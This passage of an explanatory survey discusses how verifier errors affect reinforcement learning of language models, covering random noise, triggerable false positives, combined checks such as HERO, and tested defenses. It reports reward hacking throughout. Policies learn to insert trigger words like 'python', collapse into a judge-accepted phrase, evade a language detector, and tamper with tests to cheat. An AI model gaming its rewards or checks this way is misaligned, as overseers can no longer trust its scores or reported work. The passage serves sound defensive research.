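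Changing a judge's internal activations worked better. In a separate test on 45 pairs, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from about 67% to 76%. Errors caused by emotional language became rarer, but hedged agreement rose from 27% of errors to 64% of the remaining ones. In one example, a user who is burning out asks whether their manager is right that working late every night is the only way to prove commitment. The response says there is "some truth" in the manager's view and suggests a middle ground. Fact checkers and judges can both miss this kind of response because it contains no false facts or obvious flattery.

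## What training does with a verifier's mistakes

Training shifts a policy's responses towards whatever the verifier accepts, so a verifier that reliably catches a failure on a fixed test set may stop catching it during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that how often a verifier makes an error matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

### Random errors and the size of the signal

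Suppose first that the errors are random. The verifier accepts every wrong response with the same probability, the false-positive rate (FPR), and rejects every correct one with the same probability, the false-negative rate (FNR). A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong responses at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate.

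GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If a share c of the responses are correct, the average is FPR + J · c, which leaves

- (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J · c) = J · (1 − c) for a correct response;
- FPR − (FPR + J · c) = −J · c for a wrong one.

A perfect verifier would leave 1 − c and −c, so random errors shrink both by the factor J.

Gupta and Joshi cite two verifiers for MATH-500. The rule-based checker has no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its J is about 0.90. The language model has 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its J is about 0.50. If half the responses to a problem are correct, a correct response's expected reward is 0.45 above the group average with the rule-based checker and 0.25 above it with the language model, compared with 0.5 for a perfect verifier. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's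 rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its sign.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies for a whole training run. If J is positive, the policy should reach the same accuracy as it would with a perfect verifier, but more slowly. If J is zero, the policy should drift, and if J is negative, it should get worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

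| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The turning point is at zero, as predicted. But the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unclear whether they would have caught up.

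At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, possibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With groups of eight and a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, correct responses score about 0.75 higher than wrong ones on average after GRPO's adjustments if all the errors are false negatives, but only 0.60 higher if all are false positives. For a problem that the policy solves 87% of the time, the two figures swap. Which error does more harm should therefore depend on how hard the problems are. This could explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more harmful, since it used GSM8K's easier school problems.

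The same paper disputes the claim that random errors only slow learning. In its experiments with two small Qwen2.5 models, sampling more responses per problem to make up for the errors brought sharply diminishing returns, and a gap in accuracy remained. A KL penalty may also make the gap persist. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, a policy trained with such a penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, however long it trains.

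Moderate random noise is often tolerable, though. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained on programming problems with different error rates. The best average test score in a run was 0.892 when the rate of each type of error was 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. At 50%, J is zero, so the verdicts did not contribute to the score. Tolerance also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and progress should, in theory, only be slower.

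### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Many real errors depend on some feature of the response rather than occurring at random, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the right answer. They added one flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect verifier and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 20.6% of the sums right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

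| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
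| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models did more than insert the magic word into their usual answers. With "Certainly", they opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, so accuracy leveled off but did not collapse. The reward for "python" taught them to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented output, and this habit conflicts with getting the sum right.

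Egashira and colleagues predict which triggers are dangerous using a trigger's conditional advantage, which they define as the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are correct. Under a perfect verifier, each correct response would have an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.5. If ten responses contain the trigger and only one of them is correct, the conditional advantage is (2 − 9 × 0.5) / 10 = −0.25, so rewarding the trigger mostly rewards wrong responses.

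Before training, this verifier would look good because it wrongly accepts only nine of the 80 wrong responses, or 11%. That makes J about 0.89, nearly the same as for the rule-based checker on MATH-500. If every response contains the trigger after training, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is zero.

The harm from a verifier's flaw also depends on how often the policy uses the trigger at the start of training. For OLMo, the phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had similar conditional advantages, −0.13 and −0.14. Rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of its responses, reduced accuracy to about 2%. Accuracy still reached about 89% with "let me verify", which appeared in 5.9%. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that rewarded the word did it no harm.

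A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a worse policy. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start of training than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it were less accurate. The policies probably learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

False negatives that depended on the response did much less damage, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated words in a way that evaded the language detector.

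### Flaws in real verifiers

Weak unit tests are fairly harmless in training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with tests that accepted some wrong programs. The share of false positives did not grow in any family, and it shrank slightly in one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The effect was probably small because each set of tests has its own gaps, so no single habit gets past all of them as "python" did. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a limited set of tasks.

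Errors in the answer key do more harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe these answers as the model's own mistakes. Accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with correct answers, and no better than when the model was rewarded for putting any answer in a box, whether or not it was correct. The policy can't trigger these errors on demand, but they reward mistakes it was already likely to make.

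LLM judges and process reward models have caused the most severe collapses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs shrank to the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Policies trained on a process reward model alone have earned rising reward while solving fewer problems.

A respectable J on a fixed test does not rule this out. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so a judge's J is twice its accuracy minus 1. They then used some of the judges as rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On the test, Qwen3-1.7B was right 81.1% of the time, a J of 0.62, and Llama-3.2-3B was right 61.0% of the time, a J of 0.22. If their errors were random, both should have improved the policy. Gupta and Joshi report that both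 made it worse, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. The training problems came from a different dataset, where the weaker judges' J may have been lower, but the result is hard to explain with random errors.

Whether a policy discovers a flaw also depends on what it learned earlier. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers first trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six, both Qwen models, were cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true accuracy collapsed.

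Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. This matters because Qwen models can improve with almost any reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but helped Llama and OLMo models little or not at all. One suggested explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Others think that training strengthened skills the model already had. Either way, a higher score on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a Qwen model learned anything from a verifier. The survey also contains little on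 whether safety classifiers or sycophancy checks remain reliable during training.

### Sums, gates and HERO

A developer who uses several checks to cover different failures has to combine their verdicts into one reward. Suppose there are five checks, each for a different fault. Each check accepts 90% of the responses that meet its criterion and 10% of those that don't, and the checks' errors are independent.

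If five independent checks are each right 90% of the time, a gate that requires all five to pass accepts only 0.9⁵ = 59% of fully good responses. It accepts a response with one fault 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 7% of the time, because the relevant check must miss the fault and the other four must pass the response. If the reward is instead the average of the five verdicts, the good response scores 0.90 on average and the faulty one 0.74. The fault lowers the expected reward by 0.16 under averaging and by 0.52 under the gate.

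The gate may leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If a policy meets each of five criteria independently half the time, about 3% of its responses pass all five checks, and 78% of groups of eight contain no passing response. GRPO gets no signal from such a group, whereas an average still rewards a response more for meeting four criteria than for meeting two. A gate rejects fewer good responses when its checks make errors on the same ones. If all five checks wrongly rejected the same tenth of the good responses, the other 90% would pass.

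*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents HERO, a method that combines a rule-based answer checker with a reward model. The checker divides responses into those it accepts and those it rejects, and the reward model ranks the responses within each group. The two have opposite weaknesses. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but missed 32% of correct ones. At its most lenient setting, the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, missed only 8% of correct answers but accepted 46% of wrong ones.

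Within each group, HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately for accepted and rejected responses, so that s runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The reward is

- 1 − β + 2βs for an accepted response;
- −α + 2αs for a rejected one.

With α and β at 0.05, rejected responses earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. If the checker accepts two responses that the reward model scores at 2 and 6, and rejects three that it scores at 1, 4 and 7, the accepted ones earn 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones earn −0.05, 0 and 0.05. The rejected response with a score of 7 still earns less than the accepted one with a score of 2. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

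The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 easily checked problems and compared HERO with weighted sums of the same two signals.

| Reward | Easily checked problems | Problems that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Answer checker only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Sum, 10% weight on the checker | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Sum, 50% weight on the checker | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, 90% weight on the checker | 55.9% | 60.4% |
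| HERO without the extra weighting | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best sum of the checker's and reward model's scores did barely better than the checker alone. HERO still did well without the extra weighting, so most of its lead came from keeping the scores of accepted and rejected responses apart. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference.

Tao and colleagues trained without the gate on problems whose answers the checker couldn't confirm, using the reward model as the only reward. The reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150.

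HERO depends on an accurate checker, and training on hard-to-check problems improved accuracy on easily checked ones by only 1.7 points over the reward model alone. The narrow ranges also offer less protection when the checker rejects a whole group. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a spread of 0.1 between rejected responses counts as much as a spread of 1. In those groups, the policy learns only from the reward model, including its flaws.

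An accurate gate also helped in other comparisons. VeriGate, which uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, did far better than the step scores alone. But Gupta and Joshi also describe a case where a gate did worse than a softer combination. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct. Giving those answers extra weight in a majority vote improved training for all 15 model-benchmark pairs, while discarding everything the verifier rejected made training worse. A gate is therefore suitable when the check seldom rejects good responses and no other quality should make up for the fault, as with dangerous instructions. A less reliable check is better used as one part of an average, or to rank responses that have already passed the gate.

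### Defenses tested in training

If errors are random and their rates known, a developer can correct for them. The usual correction replaces each reward r with

(r − FPR) / J

For the language model verifier on MATH-500, the correction sets the reward for acceptance to 1.32 and for rejection to −0.67. Correct responses then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The developer has to apply the correction after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates and uses them to remove the bias from the training signal. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of at most 6.7 points on mathematics with real reward models. A similar correction failed when wrong reference answers followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. No study in the survey tested such a correction against a false positive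 that the policy could trigger. The correction might make that problem worse, because a response that fools the verifier would earn 1.32 instead of 1.

Another defense is to use a more accurate verifier occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing so every ten steps was enough to get most of the runs that had leveled off improving again. When the trigger was "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing collapse required the perfect verifier every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the perfect one. Using the perfect verifier that often is expensive if it is a human expert.

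Developers can also repair the verifier. In one study in the survey, researchers searched a judge's likely outputs for strings that fooled it, then retrained the judge on those strings. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. But another search found new strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. For leaky unit tests, sampling 16 programs per task before training showed where wrong code would pass, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. Using a more accurate answer checker helped less than expected. One checker classified answers much better than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

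Only seven studies in the survey tested a defense against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. None of the defenses has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's responses at the start and end of training, and tracking an independent measure of correctness alongside the reward. If J falls between the two measurements, the policy may have learned to trigger false positives, even if the verifier's score on its original test set is unchanged.
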